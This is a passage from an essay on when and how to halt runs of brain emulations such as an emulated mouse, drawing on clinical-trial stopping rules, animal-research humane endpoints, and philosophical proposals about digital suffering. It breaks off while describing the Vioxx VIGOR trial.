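Stopping a trial for harm usually requires less evidence than stopping it for benefit, as the FDA accepts in its draft. Wrongly stopping for benefit may lead doctors to give a useless drug to thousands of people, whereas wrongly stopping for harm means patients miss out on a drug they didn't yet have. Waiting for better evidence of harm also puts the trial's participants at risk, because they are taking the drug now.

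In practice the committee accepts a higher chance of wrongly finding harm than of wrongly finding benefit. When the arrhythmia investigators later tested moricizine alone, their committee allowed 5% for harm and 2.5% for benefit. With five looks and Pocock's method, raising the allowance from 2.5% to 5% would lower the z-score limit from 2.41 to 2.12.

The FDA suggests an exception when the drug also seems to be working. A committee may then want firmer evidence of a side effect, since it has to weigh the harm against the benefit. A drug that doctors already prescribe widely is probably another exception, because a weak result might not persuade them to stop prescribing it.

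Some harms can be so recognisable as drug reactions that one case is evidence by itself. The FDA mentions agranulocytosis, a dangerous collapse in white blood cells, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. Heart attacks in a trial of elderly people are different because some would happen anyway, so the committee has to compare groups to tell whether the drug adds to them. An emulation's distress marker could be of either kind. If it never appears in undisturbed runs, one appearance should be enough to halt. If it sometimes appears for no apparent reason, the laboratory needs to count appearances and set a limit on them.

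Committees also stop trials for harm without any set boundary. The EARLY trial tested two doses of the drug atabecestat in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Its plan had stopping rules for futility but none for benefit. Dosing stopped because of serious rises in liver enzymes, after the trial had enrolled 557 of a planned 1,650 participants. According to Ciolino and colleagues, that decision came from weighing the drug's risks against its possible benefits. The investigators followed the participants for another six months without the drug and confirmed that it had also worsened their thinking within three months of starting treatment.

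Weighing harm against benefit is awkward for an emulation. A patient in a trial may benefit from the drug, but when a laboratory keeps an emulated mouse in a state of fear, all the benefit goes to others. That argues for stopping on weaker evidence of harm than clinical trials do.

### Stopping when the answer is out of reach

A trial can also stop because it is unlikely to produce a significant result. Statisticians usually measure this by conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result given the data so far. This probability depends on what they assume about the remaining patients.

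In a hypothetical trial, Z must reach 1.96 at the end, and its expected final value is 3.24 if the drug works as hoped. Halfway through, Z is only 0.5. The final Z is the sum of the 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35 already accumulated and the second half's contribution, which varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √0.5 = 0.71.

If the drug works as hoped, the second half should contribute 1.62 on average, and the trial has a 51% chance of success. If the effect is as small as it has looked so far, the second half should contribute 0.35, and the chance is 4%. If the drug does nothing, the chance is 1%. The forecast therefore depends on whether the committee still believes the original assumption. Predictive power averages the chance of success over the plausible effects, weighting each by how well it fits the data. Starting from no opinion about the effect, it is about 11% here. Ciolino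 and colleagues report that a trial is typically considered futile when the figure is below 10–20%.

The SHINE trial, which tested intensive control of blood sugar after a stroke, set its futility limits as p-values at four interim looks. It stopped at the fourth, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. A good outcome had occurred in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard-treatment group. The futility rule was non-binding, so the committee could overrule it. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international body of regulators and drug companies, recommends non-binding futility rules. If investigators calculate their limits for benefit assuming that the committee will always follow the futility rule, and it doesn't, the false-positive rate rises above the planned level.

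The choice of spending function can also affect whether a trial stops for futility. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed data from a finished trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trial would have stopped at its second look under Pocock-type spending but continued, only narrowly, under the O'Brien-Fleming type.

Futility rules don't raise the false-positive rate, but they make a trial more likely to miss a real effect, and trials that stop for futility tend to underestimate the effect. They may be the least controversial stopping rule for emulations. If the remaining runs can't answer the laboratory's question, any suffering in them would serve no purpose, and the laboratory can recognize this without settling whether the emulation is conscious.

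### Bayesian safety rules

A Bayesian rule states the limit as a probability. The committee begins with a prior, its estimate of how likely each possible rate of harm is before the data arrive, and updates it with each result. It might agree to stop when the probability that the true rate exceeds 5% rises above 80%. That probability is much closer to what a committee wants to know than a Z of 2.41, and the rule works with very few cases.

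The number of looks at the data does not affect a Bayesian's updated probability, which depends only on the data, and some Bayesians argue that repeated looks therefore do not matter to them. But DeMets and Lan warn that repeated looks can raise the rate of false claims under any method, and the ICH draft applies its principle of limiting false conclusions to Bayesian trials as well. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) partly resolves the dispute by showing that suitable thresholds can hold the false-positive rate below a set level even with looks at arbitrary times, although designers can set tighter limits if they fix the times beforehand.

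The prior is the weak point, especially when there is little data. A laboratory sure that its emulation feels nothing could choose a prior so confident that ten alarming runs would hardly change the estimate. The charter therefore has to specify both the prior and the threshold.

### How far early stopping exaggerates

A trial that stops early for benefit has usually been somewhat lucky. SISCER explains this with a researcher who has two independent estimates of a drug's effect. She reports the first alone if it is very large, and otherwise reports the average of the two. Her reports will be too high on average, and so will those of a trial with one interim look, because it follows the same rule.

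In a typical trial with an 80% chance of detecting the drug's true effect, one look halfway through and O'Brien-Fleming limits, the chance of stopping at the halfway look is about 21%. On a scale where the true effect is 100, the average estimate from trials that stop there is 170. The average for the other 79%, which run to the end, is 91, because the trials with lucky first halves have already stopped. The average across all the trials is 107.

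Bassler and colleagues (2010), in a review in *JAMA*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a drug cut deaths to 80% of the usual rate in the completed trials, the figure in the stopped trials would typically be about 57%. The gap was no smaller in trials with a formal stopping rule, and it was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events.

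Several trial statisticians replied in letters to the journal that the comparison is unfair, and the example above supports them. The stopped trials report 170 and the completed ones 91, so comparing the two groups suggests an exaggeration of 87%, when the stopped trials exaggerate by 70% and all the trials together by only 7%. The critics thought a fair test would pool every trial of a question, stopped or not. By that test, early stopping does limited damage to the overall evidence on a drug. But pooling doesn't help a doctor who has read only the stopped trial, and for small trials with few deaths Bassler's warning seems right.

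The benefit seen at an early stop sometimes holds up when more patients are added. A Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after a stroke stopped at its first interim analysis, with results from 174 of 690 planned patients. The odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with the procedure, and 2.28 times as high when the investigators added the 47 patients who had joined in the meantime, though so few extra patients made this a weak check. The ICH draft asks sponsors to report results with and without such patients, and to use estimation methods that correct for the early stop.

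The bias applies equally to stopping for harm. A laboratory that halts a series of runs as soon as it has seen too much distress will tend to overstate how common the distress is. Halting may still be the right decision, but the observed rate of distress should not be treated as an unbiased estimate.

### A hypothetical series of ten runs

Suppose a laboratory plans ten runs of a mouse emulation in an experiment on fear. A program halts any run in which a distress marker appears, and the committee must decide when to stop the whole series. The marker appears in about 5% of undisturbed runs, so the committee considers that rate tolerable, but it has decided that 25% is not. These figures are invented. The example also assumes that the marker is reliable and that the ten runs provide independent evidence, and both assumptions are doubtful.

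Z is a poor tool for ten runs, because its usual limits assume large numbers. With so few it is better to count the possibilities exactly. If the committee stops the series at the second marked run, the series finishes only when there are no marked runs or exactly one. At the tolerable rate:

- no marked runs: 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599
- exactly one: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.315
- false stop: 1 − 0.599 − 0.315 = 0.086, or 8.6%

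At the intolerable rate:

- no marked runs: 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056
- exactly one: 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹ = 0.188
- correct stop: 1 − 0.056 − 0.188 = 0.756, or 75.6%

If the committee instead stops at the first marked run, the series finishes only if no run is marked. The chance of a false stop is then 1 − 0.599 = 40.1%, and the chance of a correct stop is 1 − 0.056 = 94.4%.

| Stop the series at | False stop (true rate 5%) | Correct stop (true rate 25%) | Average marked runs (true rate 25%) |
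| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First marked run | 40.1% | 94.4% | 0.94 |
| Second marked run | 8.6% | 75.6% | 1.70 |
| Third marked run | 1.2% | 47.4% | 2.17 |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 2.50 |

Stopping at the second marked run roughly meets the usual standards of clinical trials, with a false-positive rate near 5% and power near 80%, but it always allows one marked run to pass without consequence. When the true rate is 25%, the laboratory completes the series 24.4% of the time, usually after a single marked run that everyone has put down to chance. The laboratory might then consider its experiment safe, and about 25 of the next hundred runs would show distress.

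Waiting for the second marked run instead of stopping at the first adds an average of 0.76 marked runs per series when the experiment is harmful, and avoids a needless stop in 31.5% of series when it isn't. Which matters more depends on the consequences of a stop. A 40% rate of false stops is intolerable if each one means abandoning a year's work, but only a nuisance if it means saving snapshots and asking the committee to look at the logs for a day. A compromise would be to halt and review at the first marked run and end the series at the second. The committee would then review about 40% of harmless series and end 8.6% of them.

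A longer series gives better evidence but causes more distress. With twenty runs and a stop at the third marked run, the false-stop rate falls to 7.5% and the rate of correct stops rises to 90.9%, but when the true rate is 25%, the series contains an average of 2.9 marked runs before it ends. Patients in drug trials also come to harm while evidence builds up, but a drug trial may save many more patients afterwards. In an emulation experiment, the extra evidence is mostly about whether the experiment itself is cruel.

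Under a Bayesian stopping rule, the same results can stop a series or let it continue, depending on the committee's prior. Suppose the rule is to stop once the probability that the true rate exceeds 5% passes 80%. If the committee initially treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a marked first run raises that probability to 99.75%, and even one marked run in a full series of ten leaves it at 90%. If its prior is instead worth twenty earlier runs, one of them marked, a marked first run raises the probability only to 74%, and the series continues. Two marked runs out of ten bring it to 82%, which is enough to stop.

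The running score, or e-value, suits a laboratory that doesn't know how many runs it will make. The score starts at 1. A marked run is five times as likely at a rate of 25% as at 5%, so it multiplies the score by 5, and an unmarked run multiplies it by 0.75/0.95 ≈ 0.79. If the true rate is 5%, the multipliers average exactly 1 (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.75/0.95), so the score doesn't tend to grow. By a standard theorem, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if the runs go on for ever and someone checks after each one.

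In a series of ten, the score reaches 20 if the first two runs are both marked, or otherwise at the third marked run. Stopping at 20 gives a false stop only 1.3% of the time, but it detects the 25% rate only 48% of the time, much less often than stopping at the second marked run. At the 25% rate, the score would almost certainly pass 20 eventually if the laboratory kept going, but only after at least two marked runs and usually three or more.

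## The main alternatives to a monitoring committee

The calculations above are for deciding when to end a series of runs, and they are of little use until several runs have finished. Animal laboratories act faster. A technician who finds a mouse in severe pain should deal with that mouse the same day, whatever the experiment has shown so far. Writers on the ethics of emulation have mostly used animal research as their model, rather than clinical trials. Others would design emulations so that they do not suffer, or would not run them at all, and some think present emulations contain nobody to protect.

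### Treating an emulation as the animal it copies

The animal-research approach is based on a principle from Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* gives his example. If he pinches a lab rat's tail, the rat squeals and runs away, and animal-research rules treat this strictly. If he puts on virtual-reality gloves and pinches a simulated rat's tail, nobody knows for certain whether he has hurt anything. His answer is that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence".

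This principle puts the burden of proof on the experimenter. A laboratory that wants to do something to an emulated mouse that it could not do to a live one must first show that the emulation lacks the property that makes the act wrong, but it does not have to settle what consciousness is. Sandberg told Ars Technica that the simplest evidence would be electrical activity in the emulation that looks nothing like the animal's. He said an emulation stuck in the equivalent of an epileptic seizure probably isn't conscious either, though he found that case closer to being worrisome.

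The principle covers more than pain. In a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg also raised the quality of an emulation's life and the harm of killing it. He suggested giving emulated mice virtual painkillers, which he thinks could work far better than real ones because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would help in many experiments, but not in studies of pain, which need those signals. Virtual painkillers might also do nothing for fear or depression.

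Taking the analogy seriously means adopting the whole system of protections used in animal research. Researchers follow the three Rs: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less pain. The closest equivalent to a stopping rule is the humane endpoint, a point set in advance at which staff end an animal's pain or distress by treating it, killing it or stopping the procedure. In a cancer study, for example, staff might kill a mouse when its tumour reaches a set size or when it has lost a fifth of its body weight, rather than wait for the tumour to kill it.

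European law makes much of this compulsory. Directive 2010/63/EU protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. A public authority must evaluate and authorise each project before it starts and classify the severity of its procedures. Laboratories must, as far as possible, use early, humane endpoints instead of death. The directive forbids procedures likely to cause severe, long-lasting suffering that nobody can relieve, though a member state can make a provisional exception. Every laboratory needs a designated veterinarian, staff responsible for the animals' welfare, and an animal-welfare body that follows projects as they proceed. The people in charge of a project must ensure that any unnecessary suffering stops.

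In the United States, an institutional animal care and use committee reviews each project, inspects the laboratory every six months and can suspend work that departs from what it approved. One member must be a veterinarian and another must have no other tie to the institution. Federal rules also require staff to kill an animal painlessly, during the procedure if appropriate, when it would otherwise suffer severe or chronic pain that they cannot relieve.

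The case for this approach is strong. Staff know what a normal animal looks like and can act within minutes, without a control group or statistics, while a trial committee may meet twice a year. A humane endpoint also protects each individual, whereas a stopping boundary allows some harm while evidence builds up. In the ten-run example, the program that halted every marked run was in effect applying a humane endpoint, and the committee's boundary determined only whether the next run should begin. A laboratory could sensibly use humane endpoints within runs and a stopping boundary between them.

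Stopping an experiment quickly might matter much more for an emulation than for an animal. Ars Technica reports that software brains could run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, an emulation would live through 19 years during a ten-minute phone call to the committee's chair. No technician could react in time either, so the endpoint would have to be automatic. The first mouse emulations will probably be far slower, since most large brain simulations of the early 2010s ran at least a thousand times slower than a real brain.

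Transferring the endpoints is harder. Technicians judge a mouse mostly by its weight, posture, fur and movement. An emulation has these only if somebody has simulated them, and simulated movement can be misleading, as with the digital sphinx, in which a worm's wiring appeared to walk like a fly. A program can inspect every emulated neuron, which no veterinarian can do with a live mouse. But nobody has experience of recognising distress that way, so an "experienced observer" of emulations does not yet exist.

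The law also covers less than the analogy suggests. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, considers extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals, but points out that the act excludes farm animals, rats and mice, and that some scholars find it poorly enforced or even harmful. An emulated mouse treated like a real one would therefore have no protection under the act. A separate policy requires American laboratories that take federal health funding to protect their mice, but it would not cover a company emulating a mouse with its own money. European law protects "live" vertebrates, including mice, but that term presumably excludes software.

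The European animal-welfare body may also lack independence. Its only required members are the people responsible for the animals' care and, in a laboratory that does experiments, one scientist. All of them, and the veterinarian who advises them, may work for the laboratory. That may be tolerable when the signs of suffering are as plain as a limp, but much less so when they are patterns of activity open to interpretation.

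Chomanski doubts that outside oversight would protect emulations from their makers. By his definition, an emulation is extremely vulnerable because only its makers can provide some of what it needs for a good life, and they can withhold it at will. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that one man will always hold a remote control that can alter the child's personality or kill it. Accepting would be harmless if everyone reliably did what is right, but wrong if everyone were cruel, and an inspectorate would not help then because cruel people would staff it. Real people are in between, so Chomanski wants institutions to give everyone involved, including the inspectors, an incentive to protect emulations. He finds little solid evidence that existing research review boards protect human participants, and notes that there is no agreed way to measure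 whether they do.

Chomanski suggests competition as a way to protect human emulations. An emulated person who could earn money could hire a protection agency and switch to another if it did badly, or choose which country to be a citizen of. An emulated mouse can do neither, so he would let outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulated animals and keep part of the damages. He admits that plaintiffs would then profit from abuse, and suggests that companies selling liability insurance to laboratories might limit the problem.

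A lawsuit is limited as a way of stopping a run because it comes after the suffering and the evidence would be in logs that the laboratory owns. Its main use might be indirect, since an insurer that expected to pay for abused emulations would have reason to demand an independent monitor as a condition of cover, much as a lender demands an audit. Chomanski doesn't suggest this arrangement, which would give a committee some leverage over a company that needs neither government money nor permission. His scepticism about inspectors also applies to trial committees, but it isn't a reason to leave decisions to the laboratory. He counts the maker's discretion among the things that make an emulation vulnerable, and a committee at least limits that discretion.

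### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Humane endpoints assume that staff can recognise suffering when it occurs. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley think people cannot do this for digital systems in general. Theories of consciousness range from the view that electrons are conscious to the view that human consciousness is an illusion. Behaviour is a poor guide because people can compare it with feeling only in their own case, and they know they can suffer without showing it. In 2022 they proposed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent, which would permit advanced digital systems only if people can work out what those systems experience, and would then keep them out of states that involve suffering.

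They get access through a test of functional connection. Two systems are functionally connected if one could turn into the other through a series of small replacements that each preserve how the system works, at whatever level of detail determines its behaviour. No single step may replace more than a tenth of the system. The replacements only have to be possible under the laws of nature. A digital system passes if it has this connection to some possible normal human, meaning a conscious, rational adult whose mind is unaltered by drugs, implants or disorders.

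Passing matters because of the "dancing qualia" argument, which Saad and Bradley adapt from the philosopher David Chalmers. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.

1. A woman is looking at a red apple. Engineers could replace her neurons, a few at a time, with chips that do the same job, until her whole brain is digital.
2. Suppose that the digital brain at the end has a very different experience, and sees green.
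3. Then the experience changes somewhere along the series. If ten replacements of a tenth each take it from red to green, at least one of them must account for a tenth or more of the difference, which she ought to be able to notice.
4. Engineers could install that one replacement, remove it and install it again, and her experience would flip back and forth.
5. Every version of her brain works in the same way, so her behaviour never changes. If someone asks whether anything odd is happening, she says that she is still looking at a red apple.
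6. It is implausible that a rational, attentive person would fail to notice this. So the experience of the digital brain is probably similar to the original's.

The same steps apply to pain. If the digital brain felt no pain where the woman would, engineers could turn her pain on and off while she kept complaining at the same rate.

An obvious objection is that the argument's setup guarantees its result. The woman's report depends only on how her brain works, and every version works the same way, so her report could not change. Someone who thinks that feeling depends on living cells will expect this result and say that she is mistaken. Saad and Bradley answer that if rational beings could have twins that work identically but are hopelessly wrong about their own experience, it would be a remarkable coincidence that evolution produced the rational ones. This is a fair reason to doubt the alternative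 but not a proof, and they claim only that the alternative is implausible.

They also acknowledge the argument's limits. It shows that any experience the digital system has is not very different from the human's, but not that the system has any. This hardly matters for preventing suffering, because a system that feels nothing is not suffering. The argument also does not establish functionalism, the theory that any two systems that work alike must feel alike. A copy of a person made of antimatter might work exactly as she does, but no series of replacements could turn her into the copy, because antimatter and ordinary matter destroy each other on contact. The argument therefore does not show what the antimatter copy feels.

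Operators would then monitor the functional states of a system that has passed and keep it out of any state with the functional markers of suffering. These markers include what the system says, how it behaves, and whatever neuroscience finds to accompany suffering in human brains. Operators could shield the system from things that would hurt it, or change how it processes them. They could not delete its pain centre, because the result would no longer have the connection to a normal human, so nobody would know what it felt. Sandberg's virtual painkillers face the same difficulty. Saad and Bradley discuss getting round this by allowing connections to humans on painkillers, whose experience is also fairly well understood.

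The strategy favours emulation over other routes to advanced AI. Programs built from hand-written rules do not work as a human mind does, and systems trained by machine learning are very unlikely to. An emulation copies the workings of a brain by design. Saad and Bradley conclude that other routes are morally risky and that there is a moral reason to prefer emulation.

The argument is weaker for animals such as mice, which laboratories will emulate first. The test starts from humans because people know what human experience is like, and Saad and Bradley leave its extension to other animals for later work. A mouse version could show at most that the emulation feels roughly what a live mouse feels. Sandberg's principle requires no more than that, so a successful mouse version would give his caution a firmer basis. But the sixth step of the argument relies on a rational subject who would surely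 notice a flip and mention it. A mouse cannot report a flip, and nobody knows how well it keeps track of its own experience, so an unnoticed flip would be much less absurd.

The strategy allows an "advanced" system only if it has a connection to a human, which a mouse brain lacks. Its proposers deliberately leave open which systems count as advanced. Read strictly, the strategy would therefore forbid an emulated mouse if it counts as advanced and would not apply to it otherwise.

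The strategy would also permit few of the experiments that make people want a committee. A laboratory that puts an emulation into a state like fear or depression is aiming for a state with the markers of suffering, so Access, Monitor, Prevent would rule out the run before it began. Saad and Bradley consider an exception for cases where the being's life is worth living, it somehow benefits from the suffering, and the suffering does some good overall. An emulated mouse in a fear experiment would meet only the last condition, at best. Defenders of the strategy could reply that such experiments should not take place, and many people would agree about human emulations. For emulated mice, though, this would be stricter than any law on live mice, since those laws permit painful experiments when the expected knowledge seems to justify them.

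The test needs a very good copy, and the fly models of 2026 are nowhere near one. Early attempts at a human brain would fail too. Researchers could not check the connection by building the intermediate steps, because that would create the systems under suspicion. Saad and Bradley rely instead on theoretical checks, such as laboratory evidence that one artificial neuron does what one real neuron does. They also consider accepting a looser match, which would allow simpler systems that are easier to check. But if the match is loose enough, even a laptop has a functional connection to a human, and the test is no longer useful.

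Even a perfect test would leave open who applies it. A company that certified its own emulation and then monitored the markers itself would have the same conflicts of interest that led clinical trial researchers to create committees. The strategy can still give a committee a reason to trust a distress marker, because the markers of an emulation that passes the test should mean about what they mean in the brain it copies.

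### Not running such emulations

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, has argued since 2003 that nobody should build conscious software. In a comparison quoted by Gizmodo, he describes scientists who ask for money to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits in order to study their development. Any decent ethics committee would refuse. Metzinger says the first conscious machines could be just like those infants, full of deficits that they would feel. They would also have no political lobby and no representative on an ethics committee. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, and he proposed refining the moratorium as knowledge improves.

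A rough emulation of a mouse would be something like a mouse with an unknown kind of brain damage. Some connections would be too strong, some hormones would be missing, and it might be in something like a seizure for its whole existence. The committee's distress marker would come from healthy mice, and a damaged brain may not show distress in the same way. The committee can halt a run only if it recognises the problem, so the early runs, when it knows least, would be the most dangerous.

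The scale of suffering could also be far greater than in any animal laboratory. An operator can start copies of an emulation at almost no cost and run them quickly, and an undetected error that caused distress in one run would presumably cause it in every copy. Saad and Bradley argue that the kinds of suffering people know are unlikely to be the worst possible, so a digital mind might suffer in ways that no animal ever has.

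Chomanski objects that an outright ban would give up whatever good emulations might do, and could push the work into a black market run by people with fewer scruples. Animals are among those who might benefit from emulations. Under the three Rs, a computer simulation counts as full replacement of an animal, so a moratorium might keep real mice, which almost certainly feel pain, in experiments that emulated mice could have taken over. This is a serious objection, but it depends on emulations good enough to replace the mouse, and Sandberg said in the talk that Gizmodo reported that accurate simulations will probably require tests on lab animals first. His own case for treating an emulation as a mouse also gets stronger as the emulation improves.

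Whether anyone could enforce a moratorium depends on the species. Hobbyists had a fly's wiring map running video games within days of its release, and no authority could have prevented that without keeping the map secret. A mouse map would cost around $100 million even on Schons's optimistic estimate, so only a few organisations could make one, and a government could find them. Once somebody published the map, anyone with enough computing power could try to run it. A moratorium on mouse emulation would therefore have to take effect at the mapping stage, when the work is still ordinary neuroscience and causes no digital suffering. That would be hard to justify to neuroscientists, who want the map for many other reasons.

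*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, an essay from a blog on digital minds, tries to answer some of these objections by proposing to prevent the creation of digital minds only while certain conditions last. The reasons for prevention may be temporary, since people may come to care about digital minds, learn what is good for them, and build institutions that can protect them. People have done little of this so far, and the essay argues that a rule against creating such minds would be easier to design and enforce than rules for treating them well. It sorts the events that would end the prevention, which it calls "exit conditions", into four classes. The right-hand column below applies these classes to a mouse emulation, which is an inference and does not come from the essay.

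| Class of exit condition | An example from the essay | What it might mean for an emulated mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk reduction | The risk of large-scale digital suffering is suitably low | Laboratories accept, and keep to, limits on copies and on the length of runs |
| Technological | Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a system) allows reliable monitoring of welfare | A distress marker that works in live mice also works in an emulation |
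| Epistemic | Evidence settles which systems are digital minds | Most specialists agree on how detailed a model must be before it could feel pain |
| Societal | Institutions exist that would protect digital minds' basic interests | A funded, independent committee can review every run |

An exit condition is much like a stopping rule in reverse, since it sets in advance what must happen before runs may start. Under this proposal, an independent committee could be part of what a society has to build before it lifts the ban, rather than an alternative to prevention.

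The essay leaves open which conditions to choose, and admits that some attractive ones may be too vague to use. It suggests that in practice "the evidence settles it" might have to mean that enough of the relevant experts agree. But experts on consciousness are far from agreeing about whether flies are conscious, even though they have long been free to study them. If lifting a provisional ban required expert agreement, the ban could easily last as long as an absolute one.

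More awkwardly, some of the evidence may come only from running an emulation. The essay concedes something like this when it says that a society deciding its long-term future may need to create some digital minds during the process, to learn about them or to give them a say. Laboratories could fill part of the gap without emulating whole animals, by testing models of a small region, like the 50,000-neuron piece of visual cortex that others have already simulated, against recordings from live mice. But distress probably involves much of the brain, and hormones as well, so a model of a patch of visual cortex would reveal little about it. At some point somebody would have to run a whole-brain emulation, ideally for a very short time, with a halting rule already in place.

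Others would oppose ever lifting the ban because they think it wrong to create beings that may suffer, as anti-natalists believe about human children. The essay argues that they could still accept a provisional ban as a compromise, because there is currently no rule at all. It also recommends stricter conditions where a decision would be hard to reverse. If a government lifted the ban and then restored it, it would still have to look after the digital minds that people had created in between.

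### The view that there is nobody to protect yet

Many people who work with these models think it is far too early for monitoring committees. Mineault, who dismissed the fears about tortured flies, points out that a mechanical simulation of a neuron would need electrical properties that a connectome leaves out, the full shape of the neuron's branches and the concentrations of dozens of kinds of ion channel. On this view, a committee for such a model would cost money, slow down useful work and protect nobody. It might also make the subject look silly, and so be taken less seriously when a case deserved attention.

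Even those who worry most about emulation have largely agreed that existing simulations are not a concern. Sandberg told Ars Technica that he was "not worried about any simulation right now", though he expected that to change within a few years. In 2022, Saad and Bradley doubted that any existing digital system was conscious.

Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a kind of causal power that certain physical systems have over their own past and future states. *Consciousness*, a paper on the theory's implications, considers a computer that simulates every neuron and synapse of the relevant part of a human brain, and concludes that nothing in the theory would justify calling the simulation conscious. The computer has the causal powers of its chips, not those of the brain it simulates. Similarly, a computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space and time around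 itself as the star's mass would, however accurate the program. If this is right, no emulation on an ordinary computer will ever need a monitoring committee, whatever it says or does.

*Can artificial systems become conscious?* takes the opposite position, arguing that consciousness may depend on how a mind, a body and an environment interact, whatever they are made of, and that gradually replacing all three should therefore preserve it. It points to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The same patterns emerge whether a computer runs the game or a person plays it with pencil and paper. It also cites simulated birds, which flock as real ones do.

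A simulated star has no gravity, but a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess. Neither analogy settles whether an emulation feels anything, because the dispute is over whether feeling is more like gravity or chess. Saad and Bradley's argument somewhat weakens the gravity view, since anyone who denies that the digital brain feels pain must accept that a person's pain could come and go without her noticing. They say that an adjusted version works against integrated information theory. A defender of the theory could reply that the argument replaces neurons with chips that are physically connected as the neurons were, while an emulation is a program on a general-purpose machine whose chips are arranged differently. Getting from one to the other takes a further series of replacements, and the theory implies that the feeling would stop during those.

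A laboratory can reject a committee because its model is crude, or because it relies on integrated information theory. The first reason is much easier to defend today, but the laboratory should expect it to stop applying as models improve. The second lasts for as long as the laboratory accepts the theory. Mineault notes that a fly's wiring accounts for much of its behaviour, whereas in the mammalian cortex much depends on learning. A bare wiring diagram would therefore probably reproduce less of a mouse's behaviour than of a fly's. To emulate a mouse usefully, engineers would have to add the connection strengths it acquired through experience, and probably hormones and lasting internal states as well. Present fly emulations look harmless because they leave these things out.

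Waiting until everyone agrees that a model can suffer would make monitoring harder to introduce. Sandberg has warned that once researchers have classed something as "does not matter morally", changing that classification is painful, and many will have a motive to leave it alone. If a laboratory had run thousands of unmonitored simulations of mouse brains, accepting a monitor for the next one would mean admitting that it might have needed one before. It would be easier to agree on the conditions for monitoring now, when no one's past work is at stake.

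Size would be a bad condition for requiring a committee, although it is the easiest to measure. IBM once simulated a billion neurons with ten trillion synapses, many more than a mouse has, but in a simplified form with little of a real brain's structure. The model that worried Sandberg was much smaller. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild had only 21 neurons in each region, but it connected many regions into something like a whole organism. A rule based on the number of neurons would require a committee for the IBM simulation but not for CyberChild.

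A laboratory could instead state, for each model, whether it learns, whether it has anything like hormones, whether its internal states outlast the stimulus that caused them, and whether what it senses depends on what it does. None of these features proves that a model can feel, and a simple program could have all four. But an engineer can check each one quickly, and a model with none of them needs no committee on any view that its critics have defended. Eon's fly would have one, because what it senses depends on what its simulated body does. A mouse emulation would need nearly all of them to be useful for studying depression.

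## Who should have the power to stop a run

A laboratory that accepts a monitoring committee must also decide whether the committee can stop a run or only recommend stopping it. In medicine, committees can normally only recommend, and the sponsor, which may own the drug, decides. This distinction is easy to miss. The introduction to NPR's *Q&A* (2006) credits a safety panel with stopping a 2004 trial of the painkiller Vioxx, but the statistician David DeMets later explains that such panels only recommend that a trial continue, change or end.

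### Why trial committees only advise

Trialists defend keeping committees advisory partly because the sponsor is responsible for the trial. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with committee members, who described their role as important but advisory. One statistician said that everything ultimately falls on the investigators, the sponsor and the steering committee, which is made up of the senior investigators and sponsor's staff who run the trial. Stopping a trial also means contacting the patients, taking them off the drug safely and finding them another treatment, and a few experts who meet twice a year have no staff to do it.

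The sponsor may also know things that the committee doesn't, such as the results of another trial of a similar drug. The sponsor can share this information, but according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's 2024 draft guidance warns that doing so may bias the trial.

The sponsor usually hasn't seen the interim results, so it has little basis for rejecting the monitoring committee's advice. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes a trial in which the steering committee learns only whether the monitors recommend continuing or stopping. A steering committee in that position would find it hard to refuse a recommendation to stop, because it wouldn't know what had worried the monitors.

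The FDA can ask for the monitoring committee's minutes once the trial is over, so a company that ignored a warning might have to explain itself to the agency that decides whether it can sell the drug. A Dutch trial protocol, *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, requires a sponsor that decides not to follow all of the monitoring committee's advice to send that advice to the medical ethics committee and give its reasons.

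Many charters are vaguer. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* reviewed 13 of them. Three required the sponsor or the trial's leaders to respond within a set time, four required somebody to inform the ethics committees, and two provided for informing regulators. Only two covered disagreement between the committee and the sponsor. One would bring in an outside arbitrator. The other would let the committee disband, but barred its members from making public announcements about the sponsor's decision. Thirteen charters are too few to show what is typical, but that last arrangement is plainly weak, because a committee that disbands in silence does little for the patients unless a regulator or an ethics board asks why.

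### Three disputes

In January 1999 Merck began VIGOR, a trial in more than 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, to see whether its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older one, naproxen. None of the five members of the monitoring committee was a cardiologist. As the trial went on, patients on Vioxx had more and more heart problems compared with those on naproxen.

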